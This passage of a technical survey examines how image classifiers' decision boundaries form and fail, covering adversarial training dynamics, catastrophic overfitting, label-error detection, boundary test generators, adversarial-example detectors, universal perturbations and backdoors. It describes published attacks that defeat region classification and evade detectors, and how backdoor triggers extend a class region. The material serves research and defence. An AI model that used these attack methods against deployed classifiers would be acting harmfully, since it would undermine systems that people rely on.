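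Humayun and colleagues' main experiments did not use batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a layer's values using their average and spread across a batch of examples. When they added it to the CIFAR-10 networks, delayed robustness either did not appear or appeared much later. In a ResNet-18 trained on the full ImageNet data set, local complexity kept rising. Standard ResNets use batch normalisation, so the word "always" in their paper's title is too strong. Batch normalisation may also explain why the normally trained CIFAR-10 networks in Paiton and colleagues' study had such small boundary distances.

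Longer training does not reliably bring a late improvement in ordinary test accuracy either. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), four of five networks of depth 2 eventually generalised, after delays of 20,000 to 210,000 steps. None of the five networks of depth 4 did so within 400,000 steps. At depth 8, with skip connections and normalisation, three of five generalised. These results concern accuracy, not robustness.

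### The boundary can move the wrong way

Adversarial training is meant to move the boundary away from the training images, but a step that helps one image can harm another. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured this for individual images. They define the boundary's speed as the rate at which an image's distance to the boundary changes. If x̂ is the nearest boundary point, θ the network's weights and θ′ their rate of change, then

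speed = [∇_θ F(x̂) · θ′] / ‖∇ₓF(x̂)‖.

The numerator is the rate at which training raises the score difference at the old boundary point, and the denominator is the slope of the score difference in input space. For example, suppose F(x) = 5(x − b), with b = 2 and an input at x = 3. If training lowers b by 0.1, F rises by 0.5 at the old boundary point. Dividing by the slope of 5 gives a speed of 0.1, which matches the boundary's move from 2 to 1.9. A positive speed means the boundary is moving away from the input, which makes the input safer.

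The researchers applied a single step of adversarial training to two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally to 85% test accuracy and one that had already had some adversarial training. They then examined the correctly classified images in that step's training batch that a change of less than 8/255 per pixel could move across the boundary. The boundary moved closer to 28.8% of these images in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the step was training the networks on those images.

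A single training step cannot show how many images end up less robust after a whole run. If an image's distance to the decision boundary shrank in 29% of steps and grew by equal amounts in the other 71%, that distance would increase considerably over time. Following the same images for many epochs would show whether the boundary repeatedly moves closer to some of them.

Xu and colleagues also developed a training method, DyART, to reduce this conflict. It directly penalises short distances between images and the boundary, and is meant to give the shortest ones priority. In the normally trained network, the boundary moved closer to 15.3% of the most vulnerable images with DyART, down from 29.2%. In full training runs with a larger network, DyART reached 54.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.20% for standard adversarial training and 54.28% for TRADES, another established method.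 TRADES did better than DyART against larger changes to the images.

The gain is small for a method that halved the conflict in a single step, possibly because DyART gives little extra priority to the most vulnerable images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the pull on an image at distance R is proportional to e^(−3R) and stops at R = 16/255. Just below that limit, it is still 83% as strong as at R = 0.

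### Sudden distortion in single-step training

Single-step adversarial training saves time by changing inputs with the fast gradient sign method, always by the maximum permitted amount. Training can then fail abruptly. Kim, Lee and Lee examined this failure in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-Step Adversarial Training* (2021). *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes how the failure distorts the decision boundary, so that the network resists changes of the maximum size but not smaller ones.

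A simple formula shows how this can happen. Let s be the size of the change along the attack direction, with a limit of 8, and let the score difference be F(s) = (s − 3)(s − 6). F is 18 for the original image and 10 at the limit, so the network classifies both correctly. At s = 4, F is −2 and the network is wrong. Single-step training uses only the change at the limit, so its loss doesn't reflect the errors between 3 and 6, which a multi-step attack can find.

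In an example from *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under the single-step attack jumped at around epoch 13, while accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack suddenly collapsed. A developer who tracked only single-step accuracy would have thought the network was improving just as it became vulnerable. The paper also reports this collapse with a single-step version of DeepFool, so it is not specific to the fast gradient sign method.

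*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) later found a warning sign that appears before the collapse. An attack on a training image should increase the loss, but a few attacks lowered it while the network was still only slightly distorted. A training penalty that discouraged such cases prevented the collapse. Checking for them takes little extra computation because single-step training already computes the attacks, so a program only has to compare the loss before and after each one.

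Some images are more likely than others to cause catastrophic overfitting. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), researchers grouped the training images by gradient size and trained on each group separately, using large attack steps. Accuracy under PGD suddenly dropped to nearly zero for groups with large gradients, but not for groups with small ones. The paper's method therefore adapts the step size to each image. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) proposes that the failure can come from features in the data that separate the classes but that small changes can alter.

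### Vineyard distance

In *Through the Grapevine*, Arulandu, Gottschalk and colleagues (2026) use one number, the vineyard distance, to summarise how a boundary changes over a whole training run. In their test, a network learned to separate the inside of a circle from the outside. At each epoch, they computed the network's output, between 0 and 1, across a grid covering the plane.

The network's output is like a landscape. A well-trained network produces a plateau of height 1 inside the circle and a plain of height 0 outside. If water rose over the landscape, it would surround the plateau at some height b and cover it at height d. The pair (b, d) describes the enclosed region, and a perfect classifier gives (0, 1). During training, this pair traces a path called a vine. The vineyard distance is the total length of all such paths, with each part weighted by (d − b)/√2 so that faint features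 count for little. The weighted length of a straight piece is the larger of the changes in b and d, multiplied by the average weight at its two ends.

Three idealised runs show what the number measures:

- **The region closes early.** The output starts at 0.5 everywhere, and the plateau and plain then separate steadily. The pair moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), for a distance of 0.5 × 0.354, or 0.18.
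- **The region closes late.** A ridge of height 1 first connects the plateau to the edge of the picture, so water cannot surround the plateau until it covers the ridge. When the ridge disappears, the pair moves from (1, 1) to (0, 1), for a distance of 0.35.
- **The region reopens.** If the ridge comes back and disappears again, the pair travels the same path twice more and adds 0.71.

The experiment produced a similar pattern. The researchers varied the batch size, number of layers and learning rate one at a time, with 100 runs for each setting. Values were near 0 when the network failed to learn the circle and mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 when it succeeded. The lower values in this range came from runs in which the boundary took its shape early and then sharpened. A few outliers were above 0.6, and the researchers associate high values with a boundary that kept changing between different shapes.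 Some of these changes came at the very end of training, when the network already had 100% accuracy on its training data.

Such a network is risky to deploy because stopping training a few epochs earlier or later could give a different boundary. A developer could use vineyard distance to flag the run for inspection without watching a replay. But the distance is a total over the whole run, so the developer would need to plot it epoch by epoch to see when the changes happened.

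The method also requires a lot of computation, and a grid cannot cover the input space of CIFAR-10. A developer could apply the method to a fixed slice through three images, but Arulandu and colleagues did not test this. On a slice, a region may appear to open or close only because a connected region has moved across the plane.

### Which signals could serve as warnings

These measurements differ in how close they are to practical use.

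| Signal | What it could reveal | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that lower the loss, or a gap between single-step and multi-step results | Collapse of single-step adversarial training | Adversarially trained networks |
| Local complexity | Robustness that is about to rise | Image classifiers and language models |
| Boundary speed | Images that are becoming less robust | Two CIFAR-10 networks, one step each |
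| Distance in chosen directions | Features the network has started or stopped using | Image classifiers, mostly after training |
| Magnitude potential ratio | A boundary that bends, or late generalisation | Points in a plane and modular addition |
| Vineyard distance | A boundary that keeps changing shape | A circle in a plane |

The checks for single-step training are the most useful now because they address a known loss of robustness that ordinary test accuracy does not measure. A regular multi-step attack on a few hundred images would detect the collapse, and attacks that lower the loss might give some warning before it.

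Experiments on realistic networks support using local complexity, but attacking the checkpoint is usually better. Measuring local complexity with 50 points around each of 1,024 images takes 51,200 forward passes. A ten-step PGD attack on the same images takes 10,240 forward passes and as many backward passes, equivalent to about 31,000 forward passes if a backward pass takes twice as much compute. The attack also measures robustness directly. Local complexity could still help a developer decide whether to continue a run that isn't yet robust, although the experiments don't show how often complexity falls without the network becoming robust.

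Magnitude potential and vineyard distance have detected changes in boundary shape only in two dimensions, where a developer can plot the boundary instead. Before relying on either measure for a larger classifier, developers would need to know its false-alarm rate. If 5% of training runs went wrong, and a measure flagged 90% of those and 10% of the others, only about a third of the flagged runs would actually have gone wrong.

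## Wrong labels, confused classes and irrelevant features

A map, a replay or a training metric can show that part of the boundary is wrong, but not why. The cause is often in the training data. People may have labelled some images wrongly, the classes may overlap, examples may be scarce, or the classifier may have learned to use an irrelevant feature. Each cause needs a different repair, so an analyst has to find the inputs involved and then test the possible explanations.

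### Linking groups of similar predictions

Liu, Dey and Gleich (2022), in *Topological structure of complex predictions*, developed a way to find the places where classes meet without projecting the data onto a flat map. Their program starts from a graph, in the mathematical sense of points joined by links. For images, it links each one to the five with the most similar late-layer representations. It then builds a simpler graph in four steps:

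1. It smooths the predictions. Each image's class probabilities become half their original values plus half the current average of its neighbours, and the program repeats this 5 or 10 times. It then stretches the values for each class to run from 0 to 1.
2. It finds the class whose values vary most within a group of images and cuts that range in the middle, with a slight overlap. With an overlap of 10%, one half runs from 0 to 0.55 and the other from 0.5 to 1, so an image at 0.52 goes into both.
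3. It separates each half into pieces that the original links hold together, and splits large pieces again until each has, for example, no more than 25 images.
4. It merges very small groups with their closest neighbours, draws each group as a pie chart of predicted classes and links any two groups that share an image. Small isolated clusters get extra links to nearby ones.

A pie chart with several colours, or a chain of pie charts that changes colour, marks a place where classes meet. Even a poor layout doesn't change which groups are linked, whereas a t-SNE map gives the reader only positions. The graph still depends on distances in a late layer, which can differ greatly from those in input space. It also has eight settings, which the researchers tuned partly by checking whether the picture was readable.

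The program also uses the graph to estimate where the classifier is wrong, by spreading the training labels along the links for 10 or 20 steps. Suppose an unlabelled image has four neighbours, all training images, three labelled "dog" and one "cat". After one step, 75% of the label weight that has reached the image is for "dog" and 25% is for "cat". If the classifier predicts "cat", the estimated error is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. Later steps bring in labels from farther away.

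### Cars labelled as cassette players

Liu and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Among the groups classified as gas pumps, they found seven training images labelled "cassette player" that showed cars. They suspect the photographs came from used-car advertisements that mentioned a cassette player.

To test whether this was luck, the researchers retrained the last layer 100 times and built a new graph each time. In 74 of the graphs, all seven images lay close together and next to images of another class, and in the rest, between four and six did. None of 10,000 random groups of seven images met the same criteria. The researchers chose these criteria after finding the cars, so the test shows that the discovery is repeatable but doesn't measure how many other wrong labels the method would find. On average, the retrained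 classifier's prediction differed from the label for only 1.3 of the seven images, so a list of such disagreements would have missed most of them.

In a second case, with a different cause, Liu and colleagues examined a network that sorts 39,747 Amazon products into ten categories based on their reviews and which products people buy together. The graph showed "Routers" mixed with "Networking Products", and internal hard drives in "Data Storage" mixed with "Computer Components". A network of another design confused the same categories, as did the original design on an earlier version of the data set. These repeated confusions are good evidence that the categories are at fault, since a router is a networking product and an internal drive is a computer component.

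The labeling rule may have made the overlap worse. It checked each product's listed categories from general to specific and took the first match, so a router listed under both categories became a networking product. Because the distinction depends on how a shop filed its goods, better training cannot remove it, but merging the categories or making one a subcategory of the other would.

### Chest X-rays and the confidence baseline

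The chest X-ray experiment is a better test of how many wrong labels the method finds, because radiologists had relabelled 810 of the test images. A text-mining program had extracted the original labels for all 112,120 images in the data set from radiologists' reports, and its label of "normal" or "abnormal" was wrong for 222 of the 810.

For each image, Liu and colleagues compared the error estimated from the graph with the actual error, which is 1 if the prediction disagrees with the recorded label and 0 if it agrees. They flagged the label if the two differed by more than 0.5. Of the 265 labels they flagged, 138 were wrong according to the experts' labels. A random selection of 265 images would contain about 73 wrong labels.

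The simplest alternative is to sort images by the probability the classifier gives to the recorded label and inspect the lowest first. The table compares rankings by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty item ranks above a randomly chosen sound one, which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

| Data | Faults to find | AUC, graph | AUC, classifier's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial spiral of 1,000 points | Wrong predictions | 0.95 | 0.87 |
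| Variants of the gene BRCA1 | Wrong predictions | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Chest X-rays | Wrong labels | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The graph did better than confidence each time, but confidence may be too weak a baseline. With only two classes, the classifier's prediction has no effect on the X-ray score. Suppose 80% of the label weight around an image is for "normal" and its recorded label is "abnormal". If the classifier predicts "abnormal", the estimated error is 0.8 and the disagreement with the label is 0. If it predicts "normal", the estimated error is 0.2 and the disagreement is 1. The two values differ by 0.8 in both cases.

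Apart from a rescaling step, the score is therefore the share of nearby labels that differ from the image's recorded label. The classifier affects the score only through the graph it helped build. A plain vote among each image's nearest neighbours in the same representation might work just as well, but the researchers did not compare the two.

The BRCA1 experiment used 23,376 variants of a gene in which some mutations greatly increase the risk of breast cancer. Reversing the predictions that the graph contradicted raised test accuracy from 78% to 86%. Liu and colleagues then examined 2,031 cases in which the graph's own estimate was badly wrong. These cases fell into 771 groups, and 662 of the groups (86%, although the paper prints 81%) contained at least one variant with insignificant or conflicting evidence. They take this as a sign that the labels are unreliable, but they do not report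 how many of the other groups contained such a variant. If one variant in five had insignificant or conflicting evidence, even a random group of ten would contain at least one 89% of the time.

In Purdue University's *The mind's eye of a neural network system*, Gleich recommends the tool for any high-stakes decision by a neural network. The tool missed 84 of the 222 wrong labels on the X-rays, so it could help a hospital decide which images to recheck first, but the labels it doesn't flag may still be wrong.

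### Pairs of inputs on opposite sides

The graph contains only inputs already collected. Test generators create new ones near the boundary. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) describes an early example, DeepJanus, which is designed to find pairs of similar inputs where the system handles one correctly and the other wrongly.

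For handwritten digits, DeepJanus converts an image into smooth curves and moves the points that control their shape, so the results still look like pen strokes. It scores each image in a pair by the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. The score is positive if the classifier is right and negative if it is wrong. DeepJanus then searches for pairs whose two scores have a negative product, which means that the classifier gets one image right and the other wrong, so the pair lies across the boundary. The search also favours pairs that differ from those already found and whose members are close together.

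An image that the classifier gets wrong reveals a defect only if people can still recognise the digit. Riccio and Tonella showed people misclassified images that DeepJanus had found, 90 for a good digit classifier with 99.11% test accuracy and 90 for a weak one with 84.34%. People recognised the intended digit in 69 of the good classifier's images and 82 of the weak one's, and were much more confident about the weak one's. Only one person judged each image, so a few of these judgements may be mistakes. Even so, DeepJanus clearly found many readable digits that the good classifier got wrong.

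In a second experiment, a network steered a simulated car, and the boundary lay between staying in the lane and leaving it. The researchers counted a road as valid if its sharpest bend met American design guidelines, which require a radius of at least 47 feet at the car's speed. With a network trained on varied roads, the car left its lane on 142 roads, only 1 of which was valid. With a network trained on a single wavy road, it left its lane on 229 roads, 56 of which were valid.

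The weak driving network was trained on too few kinds of road. The weak digit classifier was trained on the same images as the good one, but with a learning rate 1,000 times lower. Both produced more failures on valid inputs than their better counterparts. Boundary pairs can therefore show that a system is weak without identifying whether the training data or settings are the cause.

### Generated images and human judges

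Curves work for digits but not for photographs of dogs. Newer tools use a generative model, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic image. Changing the code slightly can change an object's shape, texture or colour instead of adding noise to the pixels.

Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, built a boundary-testing tool called Mimicry. It generates an image of one class, finds the classifier's second most probable class for that image, and generates an image of that class too. It then blends the codes the generator used to make the two images. The generator, StyleGAN, has separate layers for shape, texture and colour, and Mimicry searches for the best blend in each layer. It tries to minimise the difference between the two class probabilities, divided by their sum. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40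 give 0.11, and a tie gives 0.

The researchers asked roughly 20 people per data set which classes they recognised in the resulting images. An image counted as valid if they recognised any class in the data set. The table also includes Sinvad, an older generator-based tool, and DeepJanus, which works only on the simpler data.

| Data set | Mimicry, valid | Mimicry, original class recognised | Sinvad, valid | DeepJanus, valid |
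|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.5% | 46.0% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.4% | 41.7% | 75.7% | 81.6% |
| SVHN | 86.5% | 24.0% | 67.3% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 47.0% | 58.9% | – |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 71.1% | 18.8% | 70.7% | – |

On MNIST, people saw the original digit 46.0% of the time and the second digit 42.2%, which suggests that the classifier was often uncertain where people were too. An image that looks half like a 5 and half like a 6 should produce a near tie, so the high validity figures do not mean that most of these images expose mistakes. A tie is evidence of a defect when nearly everyone sees the same class.

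On ImageNet, people recognised the original class in 18.8% of cases and the second class in 6.4%, so most of the valid answers named some other class. The ten classes included several sharks and rays, which non-experts may confuse. The study used only ten images per tool and data set, so a few odd images could change these percentages considerably.

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) separate misclassified images that keep their original class from those that have changed class or become unrecognisable. Only the first kind shows a mistake by the classifier. They ran the same search with three types of generator and used 364 human assessments. Simple generators were good enough for MNIST. On harder data such as ImageNet, diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step, produced up to 80%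 more valid images that kept their class.

Later work has tried to control the generator more closely. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) studies how truncation affects the search for boundary images. Truncation pulls latent codes towards their average, which usually makes images more typical but less varied. A tester who uses it may get fewer invalid images but miss the unusual ones on which a classifier is most likely to fail.

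### From a Pug to a Chihuahua

Comparing two images on opposite sides of a decision boundary doesn't always reveal which feature changed the decision. In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) generated a series of images along a path across the boundary and measured what changed.

A linear formula, trained on 5,000 generated images per class, translates a classifier's last representation into StyleGAN codes. To turn a Pug into a Chihuahua, a program adjusts the Pug's representation to raise the logit for "Chihuahua" and lower the one for "Pug". A penalty keeps the new code similar to the old one, so the dog changes as little as possible. The generator produces an image from the new representation, and the program stops when the classifier labels that image a Chihuahua.

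The images just before and just after the boundary looked the same to people, even though the predicted probability changed abruptly. So the researchers trained another network to outline nine features, such as the ears and eyes, and measured the area, brightness, texture, angle and shape of each. Between Pug and Chihuahua, the ears grew steadily, but their brightness levelled off after the boundary. Between Border Collie and Chihuahua, the head, eyes and body became brighter around the boundary.

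These measurements suggest which features matter but do not prove it. Chihuahuas have larger ears than Pugs, so a generator trained on real photographs may enlarge the ears whenever it makes a dog look more like a Chihuahua, even if the classifier does not use ear size. A direct test would enlarge only the ears and run the classifier again. Wehrheim and colleagues came closer to this test by changing one unit of the representation at a time. Changing a single unit was sometimes enough to change the predicted breed, but one unit may affect several visible features.

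The same method could reveal that a classifier relies on an irrelevant feature. If a path from "cow" to "camel" turned grass into sand while the animal hardly changed, that would suggest the classifier relies on the background. The researchers mention this use but do not demonstrate it. The program can report changes only in features it has been trained to outline, so those would have to include the background. So far the method works only on generated images, and it does not work with vision transformers.

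### Separating the causes

If an analyst finds 40 photographs labelled "cow" that a classifier assigns to "camel", several people should first look at them without seeing the labels or predictions.

If nearly everyone sees a camel in an image labelled as something else, the label is wrong. The analyst can correct it, retrain and check that the boundary has moved. Tracing where the label came from is also worthwhile, because a bad search term or text-mining rule will have affected other images.

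No single label is right for an ambiguous input, where people disagree about the class or see more than one. In their ImageNet experiments, Liu and colleagues found photographs of a hook on a chain, which a ResNet tended to classify as chains, and photographs of desks with both a computer and a monitor, where the recorded label named only one of the objects. More photographs of the same kind won't help. The developer can instead allow several labels, merge the classes or collect information that separates them, such as a second view.

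**An irrelevant feature.** If people agree that the animals are cows, the analyst should look for something else that the 40 photographs share, such as sand. To test this, the analyst can edit photographs to place the same cows, and some camels, on grass, then run the unchanged classifier on them. If the predictions change with the background, the classifier is relying on it. Editing can leave visible edges that affect the prediction, so the analyst should also paste the cows onto a different stretch of sand. If the classifier still labels them camels, the edges don't explain the changed predictions on grass.

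A feature strongly linked to the predictions may still be relevant to the task. In the BRCA1 experiment, 72% of the variants predicted to be harmful were insertions, deletions or duplications, compared with 5% of those predicted to be harmless. Such mutations often disrupt the rest of the protein, so they are a reasonable basis for predicting harm. A visible difference between groups is not necessarily a defect either, as the bright and dark house numbers in SVHN showed.

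**Too little data.** If changing the background makes no difference, the training set may contain too few cows of that breed or from that angle. The analyst can add 200 photographs of such cows and retrain, then repeat the training with 200 randomly chosen cow photographs instead. If only the first set fixes the problem, that kind of cow was too rare in the training set.

The order of the last two tests matters because adding cows on sand would also teach a classifier that sand does not mean "camel". The extra data could therefore fix either fault without showing which one was present. If none of these explanations fits, the training settings may be the cause, as with the weak digit classifier. Retraining on the same data with standard settings would check this.

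Sorting by confidence still takes less computation than other ways of finding photographs to examine. The analyst should calculate the probabilities with a classifier that was not trained on those photographs, because a network that has memorised a wrong label can be very confident in it. A photograph labelled "cow" with probabilities of 0.02 for "cow" and 0.97 for "camel" may have a wrong label, while one with 0.48 and 0.47 is more likely to be ambiguous. The rankings that add up a classifier's disagreements with each label during training also take little computation.

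These lists rank photographs individually, whereas the graph groups similar ones. Seven cars in one group suggest a common source of error that would be easy to overlook if the cars were scattered through a list of thousands. But neither approach is likely to reveal an irrelevant feature that predicts the correct label throughout the data, such as grass behind every cow, because the predictions and the neighbouring labels all agree.

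## Adversarial weakness and backdoors

An attacker can exploit a classifier's decision boundary by changing an input so that it crosses the boundary, or by tampering with the training data so that the boundary moves. Defenders have looked for signs of both attacks in the boundary's shape.

### The boundary around an adversarial example

Many attacks stop as soon as the predicted class changes, which leaves the adversarial example just beyond the boundary. Cao and Gong's 2017 defence, region classification, exploits this by classifying many random points in a small cube around the input and returning the most common class. He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, tested it with 100 points per input on adversarial examples that an undefended network always got wrong. The defence restored the right class for 95% of the handwritten digits and 71% of the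 CIFAR-10 images. If the boundary there were flat, only about half of the random points would fall on the original side, so the high success rate on digits suggests that the boundary bends around these examples.

The researchers then designed an attack to defeat the defence. It searches for one small change that makes the network misclassify both the altered image and 19 points around it, so the altered image lies deeper inside the wrong region. Region classification gave the right class for only 1% of the digits and 5% of the CIFAR-10 images altered this way. The average change to the CIFAR-10 images grew only from 0.8 to 1.1 brightness steps out of 255.

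He and colleagues then moved farther from each image in about 1,000 random perpendicular directions, recording how far away the predicted class changed and which class came next. Ordinary images were usually the farthest from a boundary and had several classes around them. The simplest adversarial examples were very close to a boundary, and most directions led to one class, usually that of the original image. Examples from the new attack fell in between, and for images of digits, no single distance threshold separated them from ordinary images.

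A small neural network that received all the distances and the mix of neighbouring classes did better. On digits, it missed 7.2% of the new attack's examples and raised false alarms on 9.6% of ordinary images. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, there would be about 96 false alarms for each attack. The miss rate on the new attack's digits rose to 74.1% when the network was trained only on the simplest attack.

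The detector from He and colleagues did worst against the fast gradient sign method, which makes larger changes and often pushes images well beyond the boundary. Even after training on such examples from CIFAR-10, the detector missed 32.9% of them and wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary images. An attacker might therefore escape detection by moving an image further past the boundary. He and colleagues did not test an attack aimed at their detector. Measuring the boundary also took up to about 70 seconds per image, which is too slow for most services.

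### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows how a detector works can search for an input that fools both the classifier and the detector. Tramèr (2021) proves that building a detector that resists such attacks is about as hard as building a robust classifier, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*.

Suppose a detector accepts an original image x, and either rejects or correctly classifies every input within a distance ε of it. An attacker then changes x by at most ε/2. The defender can recover the right class by searching within ε/2 of the altered image for any input that the detector accepts. The search will find one, because x itself is in range. Every accepted input in that range lies within ε of x, so its class is correct. The detector can therefore be turned into a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2, although the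 search would take far too long in practice.

A quick way to test a published result for a detector is to compare the classifier it implies with the best known classifier. A detector that protects 90% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of 8/255 per colour value implies that a classifier exists that protects 90% against changes of 4/255, but the best known classifier at the time protected about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any known. Researchers later broke many of these detectors completely.

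Recent detectors still miss many attacks. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network to check a classifier's predictions, using attacks aimed at both networks. The detector rejects an input if the second network gives the predicted class too little probability. On CIFAR-10, when each colour value could change by at most 8/255, about 57% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the detector. This rose to 96% for attacks that instead limited the Euclidean length of the change, a type not used in training. That limit was also looser, allowing a length of 3.0, whereas changing every colour value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74.

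Some detectors offer a guarantee based on the logit gap, the difference between the two highest logits. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that if a change shifts the logits by a vector Δ and alters the predicted class, the gap before the change was at most √2·‖Δ‖. Undoing a successful attack of length ε switches the class back, so if the logits can shift by at most L per unit of distance in input space, the gap at the adversarial example is at most √2·L·ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, a detector that rejects every input with a gap of 0.71 or less catches every such attack, regardless of method.

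A detector that catches more attacks this way also rejects more ordinary images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a CIFAR-10 network whose design fixes L. To catch all attacks up to a length of 0.1, the detector rejected 10.5% of ordinary images. It rejected 58.5% for a length of 0.5 and 95% for 1.0.

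For standard networks, the known limits on L are too loose to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate L separately around each input. With a normally trained CIFAR-10 network and attacks of length 0.1, their detectors caught every attack in the main test and rejected about 30% of ordinary images. Their formal guarantee covered about three quarters of the attacks. In live use, a defender could not tell which rejections the guarantee covers, because that depends on the original image, which the defender does not have. The researchers also tried an attack that makes the logit gap as large as possible. It succeeded in at most 2.8% of attempts on ImageNet. They did not design this attack to lower the detector's estimate of L, which would be an obvious next step.

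At a length of 0.5, one of the detectors rejected 93.6% of ordinary images. Paiton and colleagues' measurements suggest that this happens because the boundary of a normally trained network lies within 0.5 of practically every image, which puts ordinary images as close to the boundary as adversarial examples can be. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and cut the rejection rate to 32.2%.

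### One change that works on most images

The attacks described so far compute a new change for every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single changes that each alter the predicted class of most images. Their program starts with no change and goes through a set of training images. Whenever the current change doesn't alter an image's predicted class, DeepFool finds the shortest addition that takes that image across the boundary. The program adds it to the current change, then shrinks the total if it exceeds the size limit.

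The change shifted each colour value by at most 10 steps out of 255, so it was hard to see, yet it altered the predictions for 78 to 94% of new ImageNet images across six networks. The program used 10,000 images for these results, but 500 were enough to fool GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. A change computed for VGG-19 also altered 53 to 74% of the other five networks' predictions.

For one change to work on so many images, the boundary must face similar directions near all of them. To test this, the researchers took the shortest change that crosses the boundary for each image. This change meets the boundary at right angles, so it shows which way the boundary faces there. A small number of directions accounted for most of the variation among these changes. A random change of length 2,000 altered 10% of the predictions of one network, CaffeNet, while a random change of the same length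 built from the 100 most important shared directions altered 38% on images not used to find those directions.

A rough calculation shows why sharing matters. The network takes about 150,000 numbers as input, and the paper's figures imply that most images are about 50 from the boundary. A random change of length 2,000 typically moves an image only 2,000/√150,000, or about 5, along any particular direction. If the change is confined to 100 directions, it typically moves the image 2,000/√100, or 200, along each. The image then moves more than 50 towards the boundary about 40% of the time, close to the 38% the researchers measured.

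The full program does better still, reaching about 85% with a change of the same length, because it chooses a direction that pushes most images toward another class. With two classes and a flat boundary, no single change could do this, since pushing images in class A toward class B also pushes images in B farther from A. With 1,000 classes, the changes sent most images into a few dominant classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that those classes occupy large regions of input space, but did not measure them.

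The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes later theory that partly attributes this weakness to the curvature of the decision boundary. The boundary can bend sharply along directions shared by many images, so one change can push many of them across it. The survey also describes evidence that networks rely on the same directions for their accuracy, so removing the weakness may reduce accuracy.

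Training on universal changes helped only a little. After one network trained for five more epochs with such changes added to half of the examples, a newly computed change still altered 76.2% of its predictions, down from 93.7%. A second round of this training raised the figure to 80.0%.

### Confidence as a warning of fragility

A defender may also want to know which ordinary inputs an attacker could easily push across the boundary. Attacking every input to find out takes too long in live use, but computing the logit gap requires only one run of the classifier. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a small gap reliably indicates a nearby boundary.

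They compared the gap with the distance to the boundary in 32 adversarially trained networks, using an attack to estimate each test image's distance. In 30 of the networks, the rank correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85. A correlation of 0.74 means that in 87% of image pairs, the image with the smaller gap is also closer to the boundary. Some images are fragile, meaning that a change of 8/255 per colour value could push them across the boundary. A threshold on the gap that flagged 95% of the fragile images also flagged 12 to 33% of the others.

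In the other two networks, the correlations were only 0.28 and 0.43, and catching 95% of the fragile images also flagged about 83% of the rest. The distance formula divides the gap by its slope, so the gap ranks images correctly only if the slope is similar for all of them or varies in step with the gap.

Both exceptions were networks trained with methods that directly enlarge boundary distances, one of them DyART. Such training may change the slope by different amounts around different images, but two networks are too few to establish this. Ngnawé and colleagues partly fixed the warning by training a small network to predict the boundary distance, using the last representation as input. For the DyART network, the share of robust images flagged fell from 83% to 33%.

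The warning is of little use for normally trained networks, in which nearly every image is fragile. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), a study of lung-tissue images, makes the same point about boundary distance itself. Very long training may also weaken the link by making the representations of a class nearly identical. An attacker can search for an input with a large gap, so a test on ordinary images does not show that the warning works under attack. A fragile prediction can also still be correct.

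Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use a classifier's confidence as a substitute for randomised smoothing that needs less computation. They run the full smoothing procedure on a few hundred unlabelled images, then set a confidence threshold that images the procedure cannot certify rarely exceed. For each new input, the program adds random noise and approves the prediction if the classifier's confidence is above the threshold.

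On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the full procedure certified 70% of images, using 1,950 classifier runs per image. The threshold approved 56% using one run per image. Both methods needed another 50 runs to choose the class. The error rate was 2.3%, below the permitted 5%. At a radius of 0.5, the threshold approved 29% of images and the full procedure certified 55%.

The 5% limit is an average over all inputs. If one class makes up a tenth of the inputs and contains all the errors, the threshold could wrongly approve half of that class. The limit also assumes that future inputs, before any attack, resemble the images used to set the threshold. An unapproved input may still be robust, because even the full procedure fails to certify some robust inputs.

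### Backdoors as short routes into one class

A backdoor resembles a universal adversarial perturbation, except that the attacker chose the pattern and the target class. Training on images that contain the pattern and are labeled as the target class extends that class's region, so that adding the pattern to almost any image moves the image into the region. Plots of the decision regions made from clean images usually miss this extension, but a program can search for it.

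Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known search, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. For each class t, it looks for a pattern p and a mask m that turn every image x into

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p.

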